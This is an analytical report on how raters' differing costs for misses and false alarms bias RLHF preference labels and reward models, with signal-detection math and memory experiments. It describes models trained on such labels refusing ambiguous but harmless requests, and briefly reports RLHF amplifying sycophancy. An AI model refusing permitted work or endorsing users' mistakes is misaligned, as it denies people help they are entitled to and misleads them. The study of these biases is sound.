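# Annotator cost asymmetries as a source of bias in preference data

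## How rater judgments become a training signal

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgments. People called raters read a model's outputs and mark some as harmful or say which of two they prefer. A training procedure then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they approved. A rater can mistakenly label a harmful output safe (a miss) or a harmless output harmful (a false alarm), and raters differ in how much worse they think one mistake is than the other. A rater who thinks misses are much worse will flag an output on slight suspicion, while an equally suspicious rater who minds both mistakes equally will let it pass. When a developer pools their labels, the training data reflects these attitudes to error as well as the raters' knowledge, and the attitudes can bias the result.

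The parts of this idea are old. Decision theory ties a choice under uncertainty to the costs of being wrong. Psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, separates how well an observer can detect a faint signal from how readily the observer reports one. Econometricians have explained lopsided economic forecasts by supposing that forecasters lose more from erring in one direction than in the other. Researchers have not yet joined these parts into an established research programme on preference data under one name, and have tested the chain from a rater's costs to a trained model's behaviour only in pieces.

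### One prompt, from raters to model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides it into three stages. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote, so that it follows instructions. Raters then compare outputs, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly. Comparisons suit matters like safety and tone, where a single correct answer is hard to write down, and most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

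*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of disagreement in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs. A user asks what to put into a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response refuses, and the other calls the question fascinating and begins to answer it.

A rater may see two responses side by side. In the most common format, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the rater marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training the reward model, and have done so even when raters had eight points to choose from. Lambert points out that the "chosen" response need not be good, only better than the alternative. Both responses could be harmless, or both harmful.

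Raters may also judge one response at a time. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built an open dataset in this way, with safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs across 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. More than 28 human annotators worked on it jointly with an AI system. The team also collected comparisons, and in part of the data it asked about helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that a rater did not have to trade one against the other in a single choice. Each harmlessness comparison carries a plain code for both responses: +1 for harmful, −1 for harmless. From these data Ji and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and what they call a cost model for harmfulness. (The name is unlucky in the present context. Their cost model scores outputs, and it contains no estimate of what an error costs a rater.)

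Human raters are still part of the process. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Many teams use a language model as the rater instead, and Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models. This report counts such a model as a rater because it also has to turn an uncertain judgment into a label.

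Several raters usually judge each item, four in MultiPref and three to five in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and the developer has to combine their judgments. The developer can average the scores or keep every label as a separate training example, but Zhang and colleagues report that the standard practice is a majority vote. If three of four raters prefer the refusal in the video-game example, the combined label is "refusal", and the reward model's training data omits the fourth rater's judgment.

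### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need a formula that connects the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training the reward model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 70% of a large pool of raters prefer the refusal, and the developer keeps all their votes, the best-fitting gap for that pair is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, about 0.85.

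Adding 10 to the reward of every response would not change the probabilities the formula returns, which is why Liu and colleagues say that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. Harshness that lowers a rater's opinion of both responses equally would therefore not affect the fit, but a preference for refusals over answers changes the reward difference, so the fit preserves it.

The last stage, optimising the model for reward, can enlarge the bias. Developers usually maximise reward with a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal solution, in which a response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours it. Suppose the model could give only the two answers to the video-game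 prompt and initially gave each half the time. With the gap of 0.85 and β = 1, it would refuse 70% of the time after training. With β = 5 and the same votes, it would refuse almost 99% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, but Halpern and colleagues also conclude that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow during optimisation.

The formula assumes that all raters share the same r and disagree only by chance. Under this assumption, the 30% who preferred the answer hold the same view as the 70% who did not, and might have joined the majority on another day. Liu and colleagues object that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards.

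When raters differ, the fit still returns one set of scores, so it acts as a voting rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a logit model of choice becoming a social-choice assumption, meaning an assumption about how to merge many people's preferences. The rule is the Borda count, which scores a response by the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. With unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the rewards, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly by that score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the theorem for hidden context, its term for anything that affects the choices and is missing from the data. A rater's attitude to misses and false alarms fits that description, although the theorem was not written with it in mind. Taking a majority vote before the fit changes the rule to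 one that Halpern and colleagues identify as Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win.

Direct preference optimisation is a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It is based on the same formula, so it has the same problem.

Some researchers loosen the assumption by giving each rater a reliability factor that multiplies the reward difference. A careless rater has a small factor and chooses almost at random, while a careful rater has a large one and nearly always picks the response with the higher reward. This handles differences in attention well enough but does little for differences in cost. Unequal costs can lead one careful rater to reliably prefer the refusal and another to reliably prefer the answer. A positive reliability factor can't produce this disagreement, because it moves a rater's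 probability closer to or further from 50% without changing which response the rater is more likely to choose.

### What counts as bias

In most settings, one of the two errors is worse than the other. *Misaligned by Design*, an economists' study of machine learning in high-stakes decisions, uses the example of pneumonia. Diagnosing it in a healthy patient is an inconvenience, but missing it in a sick one can be fatal. The cost ratio, c, is how many times worse a particular person considers a miss than a false alarm. A rater with c = 9 thinks one miss is as bad as nine false alarms. A rater who wants to minimize the expected cost of errors will say "harmful" once the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + c), so a rater with a higher cost ratio flags on weaker evidence.

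The terms "false alarm" and "miss" also apply to comparisons in which one response is safer and the other more useful. Preferring the refusal when the video-game answer would have done no harm is a false alarm, and preferring the answer when it would have helped someone plan violence is a miss. When both responses are harmless, as with two recipes for refried beans, neither choice can be a miss, so the cost ratio doesn't affect the preference.

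Bias has to be measured against a target, and the natural one is the cost ratio that the system's designers intend the labels to reflect. Bias is then the systematic gap between the labels raters gave and those they would have given, with the same beliefs, at the designers' ratio. Caution alone therefore does not make a rater biased. Collecting more labels reduces random error but not this gap.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) draws a related distinction, though it concerns a different fault, the habit of agreeing with users. When a program can check the answer, as with software tests, a reward that favours wrong outputs shows that someone specified the check badly. When the reward comes from preferences, a systematic tilt reflects the people who gave the feedback, and one cannot call it an error without saying what the feedback should have been. Liu and colleagues regard this as the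 central difficulty for statisticians, who must decide before fitting a model whether they want an average over all raters, a separate answer for each group or person, or some robust compromise.

Designers can also write a penalty directly into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and gives credit for helpfulness. This makes part of the trade-off explicit, but a person or model still has to judge which outputs are unsafe and how severe they are.

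### Four reasons why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Over three quarters of the disagreements involved things that have little to do with safety, such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, but refusals were also a frequent subject. Four sources of disagreement matter for labels about harm.

The simplest kind of rater error is random, such as a slip, a lapse of attention, or an answer given only because the form required one. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. But when Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict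 on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, which would be unlikely if those raters' errors had cancelled out.

Raters may also hold different beliefs about the facts. One rater thinks the game is obviously a game, while another suspects it is a pretext. The item often leaves out information they need. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, where the judgment depends on who wrote the text, and a rater who doesn't know that has to guess.

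Raters also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. "Harmful" is no better defined, and a rater might take it to cover any friendly treatment of political violence, fictional or not. Buyers of preference data try to prevent this with long documents full of corner cases, but these can't cover everything.

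Finally, raters may agree on the facts and the meaning of the words but still differ in the cost they assign to an error. Existing classifications tend to include this difference in a broader category. The older scheme discussed in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* lists task ambiguity, input ambiguity and annotator attitude. Xu and Jurgens sort the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors. Their annotator factors include personality, moral values and group identity, but they don't treat the cost of an error as a separate source. A rater's cost ratio may also change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels, and a shift in caution would be one way for that to happen.

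A label alone does not reveal the fourth source. Suppose five raters judge the enthusiastic answer about the video game. The first is a baseline, and each of the others differs from the first in one respect. The figures are invented. Expected costs are in units of one false alarm. Saying "safe" risks a miss, so its expected cost is the probability of harm times c. Saying "harmful" risks a false alarm, so its expected cost is the probability that the answer is harmless.

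| Rater | Probability of harm | Cost ratio | Expected cost of "safe" | Expected cost of "harmful" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | safe |
| Presses the wrong key | 20% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | harmful |
| Suspects a pretext | 60% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | harmful |
| Counts fictional violence as harm | 95% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | harmful |
| Dreads a miss | 20% | 9 | 1.80 | 0.80 | harmful |

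Four raters answer "harmful", and the dataset records the same label for each. The rater who dreads a miss and the baseline rater think harm equally unlikely, but they give different labels. Anyone who reads the labels as statements about the world will conclude that these two disagree about the answer, and that the rater who dreads a miss agrees with the one who suspects a pretext. Which label counts as biased depends on the designer's cost ratio. If it is 1, the rater who dreads a miss, whose ratio is 9, has been too cautious. If it is 9, that rater's label is the right one for a 20% chance of harm, and the baseline rater has been too lenient.

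Showing the item again would probably expose the slip, but it would not separate the remaining three raters, who would each give the same answer for the same reason as before. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" looks perfectly reliable on a repeat test. A rater with a stable cost ratio would look just as reliable.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between two responses cannot identify the hidden types of rater behind them, however many choices a developer collects. To make the types identifiable, raters must rank at least three responses. The result covers all kinds of differences in preference, and a ranking that separated two types of rater would not show whether they differed in their beliefs or in their costs.

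## How the costs of a miss and a false alarm set a rater's threshold

The rater who fears a miss deliberately flagged an answer they thought was probably harmless. A few lines of algebra explain this choice.

Let p be the probability, as the rater judges it, that an output is harmful. In the units of the five-rater example, flagging the output has an expected cost of 1 − p, and passing it has an expected cost of pc. A rater who wants the lower expected cost flags when

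$$pc > 1 - p, \quad \text{which rearranges to} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

A rater who considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad (c = 1) has a threshold of 50% and flags anything that is more likely harmful than not. The threshold drops to 20% for a rater who considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm (c = 4), and rises to 80% for one who considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss (c = 1/4). The threshold depends only on how bad the rater considers one mistake relative to the other, so a rater who worries a lot about both has the same threshold as one who worries little about either, as long as their ratios are the same.

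*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) derives the formula for content moderation at Facebook and illustrates it with a doctor deciding which patients should have chemotherapy. The doctor considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as needless treatment. In one group of six women, one has cancer, a risk of about 16%. Treating all six produces five false alarms, which cost 5, and treating none produces one miss, which costs 4, so the doctor treats none of them. In a group of eight, two have cancer, a risk of 25%. Treating everyone costs 6 and treating no one costs 8, so the doctor treats them all. The decision changes between 16% and 25%, in line with the threshold of 20%.

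The formula does not include the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. In the same example, 26% of the women and 22% of the men have cancer, and the 20% threshold minimises costs for both. It does not equalise their error rates. The doctor misses 22% of the women's cancers and 43% of the men's, because more of the men's cancers fall in low-risk groups. The base rate does affect the rater's estimate of p. A rater who knows that harm is rare in a batch should think any one suspicious output less likely to be harmful, but should keep the same threshold for flagging it.

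### Separating skill from caution

Nobody can observe p directly, only the labels. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s and 1950s, connects the two. Researchers have since used it to study radar operators, medical diagnosis and policing. It assumes that each item gives the rater some amount of evidence of harm, which one number can represent. Harmful items usually give more, but some harmless items look alarming and some harmful ones look innocent. In the simplest version the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. The curve for harmless items peaks at 0 and the curve for harmful items peaks at d′, the measure of discrimination. The rater picks a cut-off t on this scale and flags every item above it:

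$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi(t - d')$$

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the rater can only guess. If d′ is 2, a rater with a cut-off midway between the peaks judges 84% of each kind correctly.

Suppose that three raters all have a d′ of 2, that half of the items are harmful, and that each rater minimises expected cost.

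| Cost ratio | Threshold (probability of harm) | Cut-off (evidence) | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 80% | 1.69 | 4.5% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.31 | 38% | 4.5% |

These raters are equally good at telling harmful items from harmless ones. When a rater lowers the cut-off, every item between the old and new positions is relabelled from "safe" to "harmful". Some of those items are harmful and some are not, so the rater catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. Moving the cut-off doesn't move the curves. To reduce both errors at once, the rater would need better evidence, perhaps from more context or expertise, which would move the peaks apart.

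A plain accuracy score does not separate a rater's ability from their threshold. The rater with c = 4 gets 21% of the items wrong, against 16% for the even-handed rater, so a manager who ranked them by accuracy would conclude that the cautious rater was less able. But given the costs the cautious rater assigns to each kind of error, the extra errors are worth making. Over 100 items, they reduce the expected cost from the equivalent of 40 false alarms at the midway cut-off to 28.

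The base rate comes back in at this point. If π is the share of harmful items, the best cut-off is

$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-\pi}{\pi c}$$

A rater with a cost ratio of c = 4 should choose a cut-off of 1.00 for a batch that is 20% harmful. A rater who weighs misses and false alarms equally should choose the same cut-off for a batch that is 50% harmful. A rater's cost ratio therefore can't be inferred from the cut-off alone, but it can be estimated from error rates and a base rate together.

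Bakalar and colleagues apply the model to people who label posts as bullying, with an expert's verdict as the correct answer, and point out where it can fail. If posts fall into three groups (plainly fine, plainly bullying and truly ambiguous), two bell curves will not fit. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labeller may be in a hurry and care little about either error. In the second case, a third cost, the labeller's own time, has lowered their apparent skill.

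### What happens when experimenters change the costs

To test whether costs change thresholds, an experimenter has to control the costs and know the right answers. Memory experiments allow both. People study a list of words or faces, and later say whether each item on a longer list is old (studied) or new. Calling a new item "old" is a false alarm, and calling an old one "new" is a miss.

David Green and John Swets had already reported in their 1966 book on signal detection that observers usually move their cut-offs in the right direction but not far enough. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (Kantner, Vettel and Miller, 2015) quotes their remark that the observer "tends to avoid extreme criteria", meaning extreme cut-offs.

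In *Conflict and Criterion Setting in Recognition Memory* (Curran, DeBuse and Leynes, 2007), students studied 40 words and then judged 80, half of them old. In some blocks they earned 5 points for recognising an old word and 1 for rejecting a new one, so a miss lost them five times as many points as a false alarm. In other blocks the points were reversed. The top scorer won $25. Among the 38 students in the main analysis, the miss rate was 27% and the false alarm rate 17% when false alarms lost more points. When misses lost more, the rates were 13% and 34%. Discrimination hardly changed, with a d′ of 1.69 in one condition and 1.67 in the other. A second experiment with 32 students gave much the same pattern. Because real memory data do not quite fit two curves of equal width, a third experiment repeated the comparison with a measure that does not need that assumption, and again found no difference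 in discrimination.

They also excluded a few students (four in the first experiment, two in each of the others) because their cut-offs had not moved as the payoffs required. The averages therefore somewhat overstate how much people in general respond to payoffs.

Instructions can also shift a rater's threshold without money. Azimian-Faridani and Wilding, in *The Influence of Criterion Shifts on Electrophysiological Correlates of Recognition Memory*, told people in one phase to answer "old" only when confident, and in another to answer "new" only when confident. According to Curran and colleagues, this moved thresholds further than their own 5:1 payoffs did, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

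Kantner and colleagues ran the experiment closest to safety labelling, a simulated security patrol with 112 students. The students studied computer-generated figures of "suspicious" people, then had to pick them out from innocent ones. On one kind of patrol, suspects would only be stopped and questioned, and the instructions stressed that no suspicious person should get through. On the other, suspects faced "aggressive pursuit, probable injury, and capture", and the instructions stressed that no innocent person should suffer this. The figures looked so alike that the students could barely tell the ones they had studied from new ones. On each patrol, they could have avoided the more serious error almost completely by always giving the same answer. They did shift their cut-offs between patrols, but without feedback they still let 31% of the suspicious people through on the first kind and wrongly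 flagged 39% of the innocent people on the second.

Students who received feedback after each answer missed about 10 percentage points more of the suspicious figures than students who received none, on the patrol where misses were the serious error. Only 30% of the figures were suspicious, and the students given feedback had probably learned that suspicious people were uncommon and begun to guess accordingly. The effect reversed in a second experiment, where half of the figures were suspicious. A developer who scores raters against known answers might see a similar effect, since feedback about accuracy can undo an instruction about costs.

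The second experiment, with 234 students, also compared instructions with money. Each correct answer earned 10 cents, the serious error cost 20 cents, and the other error cost nothing. Without feedback, money moved cut-offs about as far as the patrol story did. With feedback, money moved them further, but students still made the serious error about 20% of the time.

### Where a rater's costs may come from

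Of the possible sources of a rater's costs, penalties and the wording of instructions have the best support, because experimenters have varied both and seen participants' cut-offs move. That support is still indirect. Bakalar and colleagues suggest using incentives to nudge overly strict or lenient labellers, citing a word-memory experiment by Curran and colleagues. Earning points for remembering words is quite different from being paid as a contractor to judge bomb recipes.

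An employer's audits could act as an unwritten payoff schedule. If auditors re-examine only items that raters passed as safe, they can catch misses but not false alarms, so a rater who wants to keep the job has reason to flag more. Fear of blame could have the same effect without any formal penalty, since a missed threat may end in a news story while a needless flag usually goes unnoticed. Economists make a similar argument about forecasters, who may lose more by erring in one direction than in the other. For raters, the effects of audits and blame are extrapolations from the payoff experiments.

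The wish to please a client could shift a rater's threshold in either direction, depending on whether the client has complained about unsafe answers or needless refusals. Green and Swets suspected that a similar wish affected observers in their own laboratory. The observers knew that the experimenter was interested in the senses, and may have felt it irresponsible to give the same answer regardless of what they heard, even when the payoffs favoured it. If so, the wish to please made them less responsive to costs.

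Personal values are the most intuitive source and the hardest to isolate. Layher, Dixit and Miller (2020), in *Who Gives a Criterion Shift?*, tested 39 people on memory for faces in ten sessions over six weeks. One block in each session carried no penalty for either error. People's cut-offs in that block still differed, and the differences lasted, with a median correlation of 0.54 between one session and the next. Curran and colleagues likewise found a tendency to answer "old" when both kinds of correct answer earned the same. Moral values seem unlikely to explain why someone would call a stranger's face familiar. Some people seem to say yes more readily, and in harm labels that habit would look just like a high cost ratio.

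### Cut-offs that move too little

If people minimised expected cost exactly, their cut-off under a payoff ratio of 3 would be the ideal one for that ratio. The table gives the ratio for which people's typical cut-off would have been ideal, calculated from the published averages or medians using the equal-width model. These figures are rough, but the gap between them and the actual payoff ratios is large. Every experiment in the table used equal numbers of the two kinds of item or chose between them at random. In the newest, *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people recruited online judged which of two squares contained more dots, with 3 points for a correct answer on one side and 1 on the other.

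| Experiment | Task | d′ | Payoff ratio | Ratio that fits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curran and colleagues, first experiment | words | 1.7 | 5 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues | dots | about 1.5 | 3 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Layher and colleagues, faces studied once | faces | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Layher and colleagues, faces studied five times | faces | 0.9 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Kantner and colleagues, no feedback | figures | about 0.2 | 3 | 1.1 |

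When evidence is poor, someone minimising costs should rely more on the payoffs and move the cut-off further. In the two rows for faces, people did not make this adjustment. The ideal gap between the strict and lenient cut-offs was about 5.4 standard deviations for faces studied once and about 2.5 for faces studied five times, but people's actual gap was about 2.0 in both cases. They came fairly close to the ideal in the easier task only because the ideal gap was smaller there.

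One explanation is that people care about being right as well as about the reward. Bohil and Maddox, in *On the generality of optimal versus objective classifier feedback effects*, report that observers whom they had told to maximise reward still gave accuracy more weight than they should have. The results of Zheng and colleagues fit this well. When a cue announced that one side was three times as likely to be correct, people moved their cut-offs 70% to 79% of the ideal distance. When one side was worth three times as much, they moved only 28% to 41%. The ideal cut-off is the same in both cases, but following the first cue makes a person right more often and following the second makes a person right less often. (Measured d′ also fell somewhat when cues pushed the cut-off away from the middle, perhaps because people cannot hold an off-centre cut-off steady. Skill and caution are a little less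 separable in practice than in the model.)

Green and Swets's explanation, that people will not ignore the evidence in front of them, also has support. In one patrol, Kantner and colleagues told students that the equipment had failed and that they would have to do without studying any suspects. The students had nothing to remember, so they should have given the safe answer every time, but they made only modestly fewer serious errors than before.

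A rater also gains little by moving the cut-off all the way to its ideal value instead of partway. For the rater with c = 4 and a d′ of 2, the ideal cut-off is 0.31. Moving from 1.00 to 0.70 covers less than half the distance but saves about 8 of the 12 units of cost that the full move would save. A rater who learned by trial and error would have little reason to move it further.

These results give limited support to reading labels as cost-minimising choices. People reliably flag more, at least on average, when the cost of a miss rises, but they don't reliably shift by the cost-minimising amount. If harm raters also covered about a third of the ideal distance, and a developer told them that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, they would act as if it were about twice as bad and flag at a 32% probability of harm instead of 10%. Similarly, a cost ratio inferred from a rater's labels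 may be much smaller than the one the rater sincerely holds.

Stating a cost ratio would not make raters use the same threshold, either. In the ten-session experiment, where everyone faced the same payoffs, some people moved their cut-offs a long way every time and others barely moved them. How far a person moved their cut-off in one session predicted how far they moved it in the next, with a median correlation of 0.75, but had no consistent relation to where it lay in the penalty-free block. Across their experiments, Layher and colleagues could not explain the differences by personality, motivation or performance on other mental tests. They concluded that people who moved their cut-offs little were able to move them further but unwilling, since many of them set very strict standards when asked to report high confidence. A developer who gives every rater the same instructions about costs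 should therefore still expect the labels to reflect a range of thresholds.

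## How unequal thresholds distort pooled labels and learned rewards

When raters apply different thresholds, a pooled label depends partly on who is in the pool. The effect is easiest to see when labels are binary and raters share the same belief about every item and differ only in their costs.

Suppose five raters have cost ratios of 1, 1, 4, 9 and 9, which give them thresholds of 50%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%. All five think an item has a 25% chance of being harmful. The raters with ratios of 4 and 9 flag it, and the two with a ratio of 1 pass it. A majority vote labels the item "harmful", and the average label is 0.6.

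That 0.6 is the share of raters whose threshold lies below 25%, not the probability of harm. An item with a 45% chance of harm would also get 0.6 from this panel. Developers with a cost ratio of 1 who read the average as a probability will flag any item that averages above 0.5. They will therefore flag everything with more than a 20% chance of harm, when they meant to start at 50%.

The majority vote applies the median threshold, which here belongs to the rater with c = 4. If another rater with c = 1 took that person's place, the median would rise from 20% to 50%, and every item between those thresholds would change from "harmful" to "safe" even though nobody's beliefs about the items had changed.

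Hiring more raters makes pooled labels more consistent but doesn't correct the distortion from unequal thresholds. If 60% of a large pool would flag an item, a panel of five drawn at random labels it "harmful" by majority vote 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time. The larger panel applies the pool's median threshold more consistently, even if the designer intended a different one.

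### A refusal against an answer

Comparisons let the same costs in by another route. Choosing a full answer risks a miss and choosing a refusal risks a false alarm, so the refusal's advantage to a rater is the difference between the two expected costs:

$$a = pc - (1 - p) = p(1 + c) - 1$$

The value of a is zero when p = 1/(1 + c), so the rater's threshold is the same as for binary labels. Real raters don't always choose the lower-cost option, so we model the probability of choosing the refusal as the logistic function of 2a, as in a Bradley–Terry model. The factor of 2 sets how sharply choices follow costs.

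Suppose half the raters have c = 1, half have c = 9, and the answer has a 20% chance of being harmful. The even-handed raters put the refusal's advantage at −0.6 and choose it 23% of the time. The cautious raters put it at 1.0 and choose the refusal 88% of the time. The refusal wins 56% of the pooled comparisons, and its best-fitting reward is 0.23 higher than the answer's. A designer with c = 3 would put the advantage at −0.2 and want the model to answer. Raters who shared that ratio would have chosen the refusal only 40% of the time.

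Optimisation amplifies the effect of a reward gap as small as 0.23. The ideal solution given earlier multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) in effect writes the exponent as r/λ, where λ is the coefficient of the penalty for drift, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old probabilities. With two responses, training multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(reward gap/λ). *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets this coefficient to 0.1 in its language-model experiments. At that value, the gap multiplies the odds of refusing by about 9.5, so a model that refused such a request 10% of the time would refuse it 51% of the time after training. With labels from raters at the designer's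 ratio, its refusals would have fallen to about 0.2%.

Taking a majority vote before fitting the reward model increases the distortion. If the developer records only the majority choice of five randomly drawn raters, the refusal wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and the odds rise about 69-fold. Real reward models may also exaggerate narrow margins. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on majority labels and on every individual label, and both kinds of model scored divided pairs about as decisively as pairs on which raters agreed.

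Some experimental evidence shows that reward gaps affect behaviour, though it concerns sycophancy rather than refusals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* compares answers that endorse a user's mistake with answers that correct it. Only comparisons between the two kinds can create a reward gap between them, just as only comparisons between refusals and answers can create one here. For each prompt, the experimenters generated 64 responses of each kind and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The experimenters then drew several responses from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more responses made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Refusals can reasonably be expected to follow the same pattern, but the experiment did not cover them.

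The worked example also assumes that all raters mind a false alarm equally and that the cautious ones mind a miss more, because it measures costs in false alarms. Cautious raters might instead mind a miss as much as other raters do and mind a false alarm only a ninth as much. Their ratio would still be 9, but the refusal's advantage would shrink to 0.11, and they would choose the refusal only 56% of the time. The pooled figure would fall to 39%, and the answer would get the higher reward. The cost ratio determines which response a rater prefers, but the absolute size of the costs affects how reliably the rater chooses it. Knowing every rater's ratio is therefore not enough to predict even which response will get the higher pooled reward.

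### When strictness cancels out

Comparisons remove one kind of difference between raters. Suppose a rater has to choose the less harmful of two full answers, where answer A has a 30% chance of harm and answer B has a 10% chance. The expected costs of letting them through are 0.3c and 0.1c. The difference, 0.2c, is positive for every rater, so lenient and strict raters both prefer B, and the strict ones just do so more consistently. In the pool with ratios of 1 and 9, B wins 79% of the time, and its reward is 1.3 higher than A's. Raters with the designer's ratio of 3 would have produced a gap of 1.2.

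The same goes for a rater who marks everything equally harshly, since only reward differences affect the fit. This is one reason to ask about harmlessness separately from helpfulness, as Ji and colleagues did in part of their data. Harshness still affects the safety labels that their raters gave to single responses, because raters judged each of those responses against their own threshold.

The cancellation requires the rater to be equally strict about both responses. Someone who worries much more about bad medical advice than about insults has a different cost ratio for each, and when one response gives risky medical advice and the other is rude, the difference between the ratios remains in the comparison. The rater must also ignore usefulness, which is hard when one response is clearly better written.

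*Distributional Preference Learning* gives a more general condition under which a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average utility to the raters. Except for some unusual distributions, it does so if the raters' deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. A refusal and an answer don't meet this condition. If a false alarm has a cost of 1, the expected cost of the answer is pc, which varies from rater to rater, while the expected cost of the refusal is 1 − p for everyone.

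### Where the distortion grows

The table continues the example with half the raters at c = 1 and half at c = 9. It shows how often the refusal wins as the answer's probability of harm rises.

| Probability of harm | Raters with c = 1 | Raters with c = 9 | Pooled | Raters at the designer's ratio, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 17% | 15% | 14% |
| 10% | 17% | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| 20% | 23% | 88% | 56% | 40% |
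| 40% | 40% | over 99% | 70% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99% | 80% | 94% |

Pooling barely matters for an answer that is almost certainly harmless. It also doesn't change the verdict on one that is probably harmful, although the even-handed raters make the majority for refusing smaller than the designer would expect. The pool starts to favour refusing when the probability of harm reaches 17%, and the designer at 25%. Between those points, the fitted reward favours refusing where the designer would answer, and a model strongly optimised on that reward will refuse. The practical effect depends on how many prompts are ambiguous in this way. It might be significant in a dataset full of questions about drug doses or lock-picking, but would be slight in one made up of clear cases such as recipes and bomb threats.

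The distortion also requires a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If one response is both safer and more useful, raters will prefer it whatever their cost ratio. Caution changes the choice only when the safer response is less useful, so pairs of a refusal and an answer are the most susceptible.

*Distributional Preference Learning* reports an experiment with reward models trained on an Anthropic dataset, in which raters had judged one part for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The models were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one on 52% of the jailbreaks. One trained only on the harmlessness labels did so on 4%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response to ordinary prompts. One trained on both sets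 of labels scored the harmful response higher on 25% of the jailbreaks. The raters followed different instructions for each part, so the experiment is not evidence about their costs, but it shows that a reward model trained on mixed labels can learn a compromise that matches neither set of instructions.

A further problem arises when raters are not spread evenly over topics. Say that a developer sends medical questions mostly to cautious raters, perhaps because they are clinicians, and programming questions mostly to lenient ones. If 80% of the medical raters and 20% of the programming raters have c = 9, and the others have c = 1, then for answers with the same 20% chance of harm the refusal wins 75% of the medical comparisons and 36% of the programming ones. With λ = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of refusing the medical question by about 60,000 and divides the odds of refusing the programming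 question by about 300. The reward model receives the text and not the rater's identity, so it can only attribute the difference to the subject. Assigning raters at random would give both topics the same mix of caution. The pooled threshold might still be the wrong one, but it would be equally wrong everywhere. (Whether real datasets have such patterns is an empirical matter, and the figures here are invented.)

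### What theorists have proved about unlike raters

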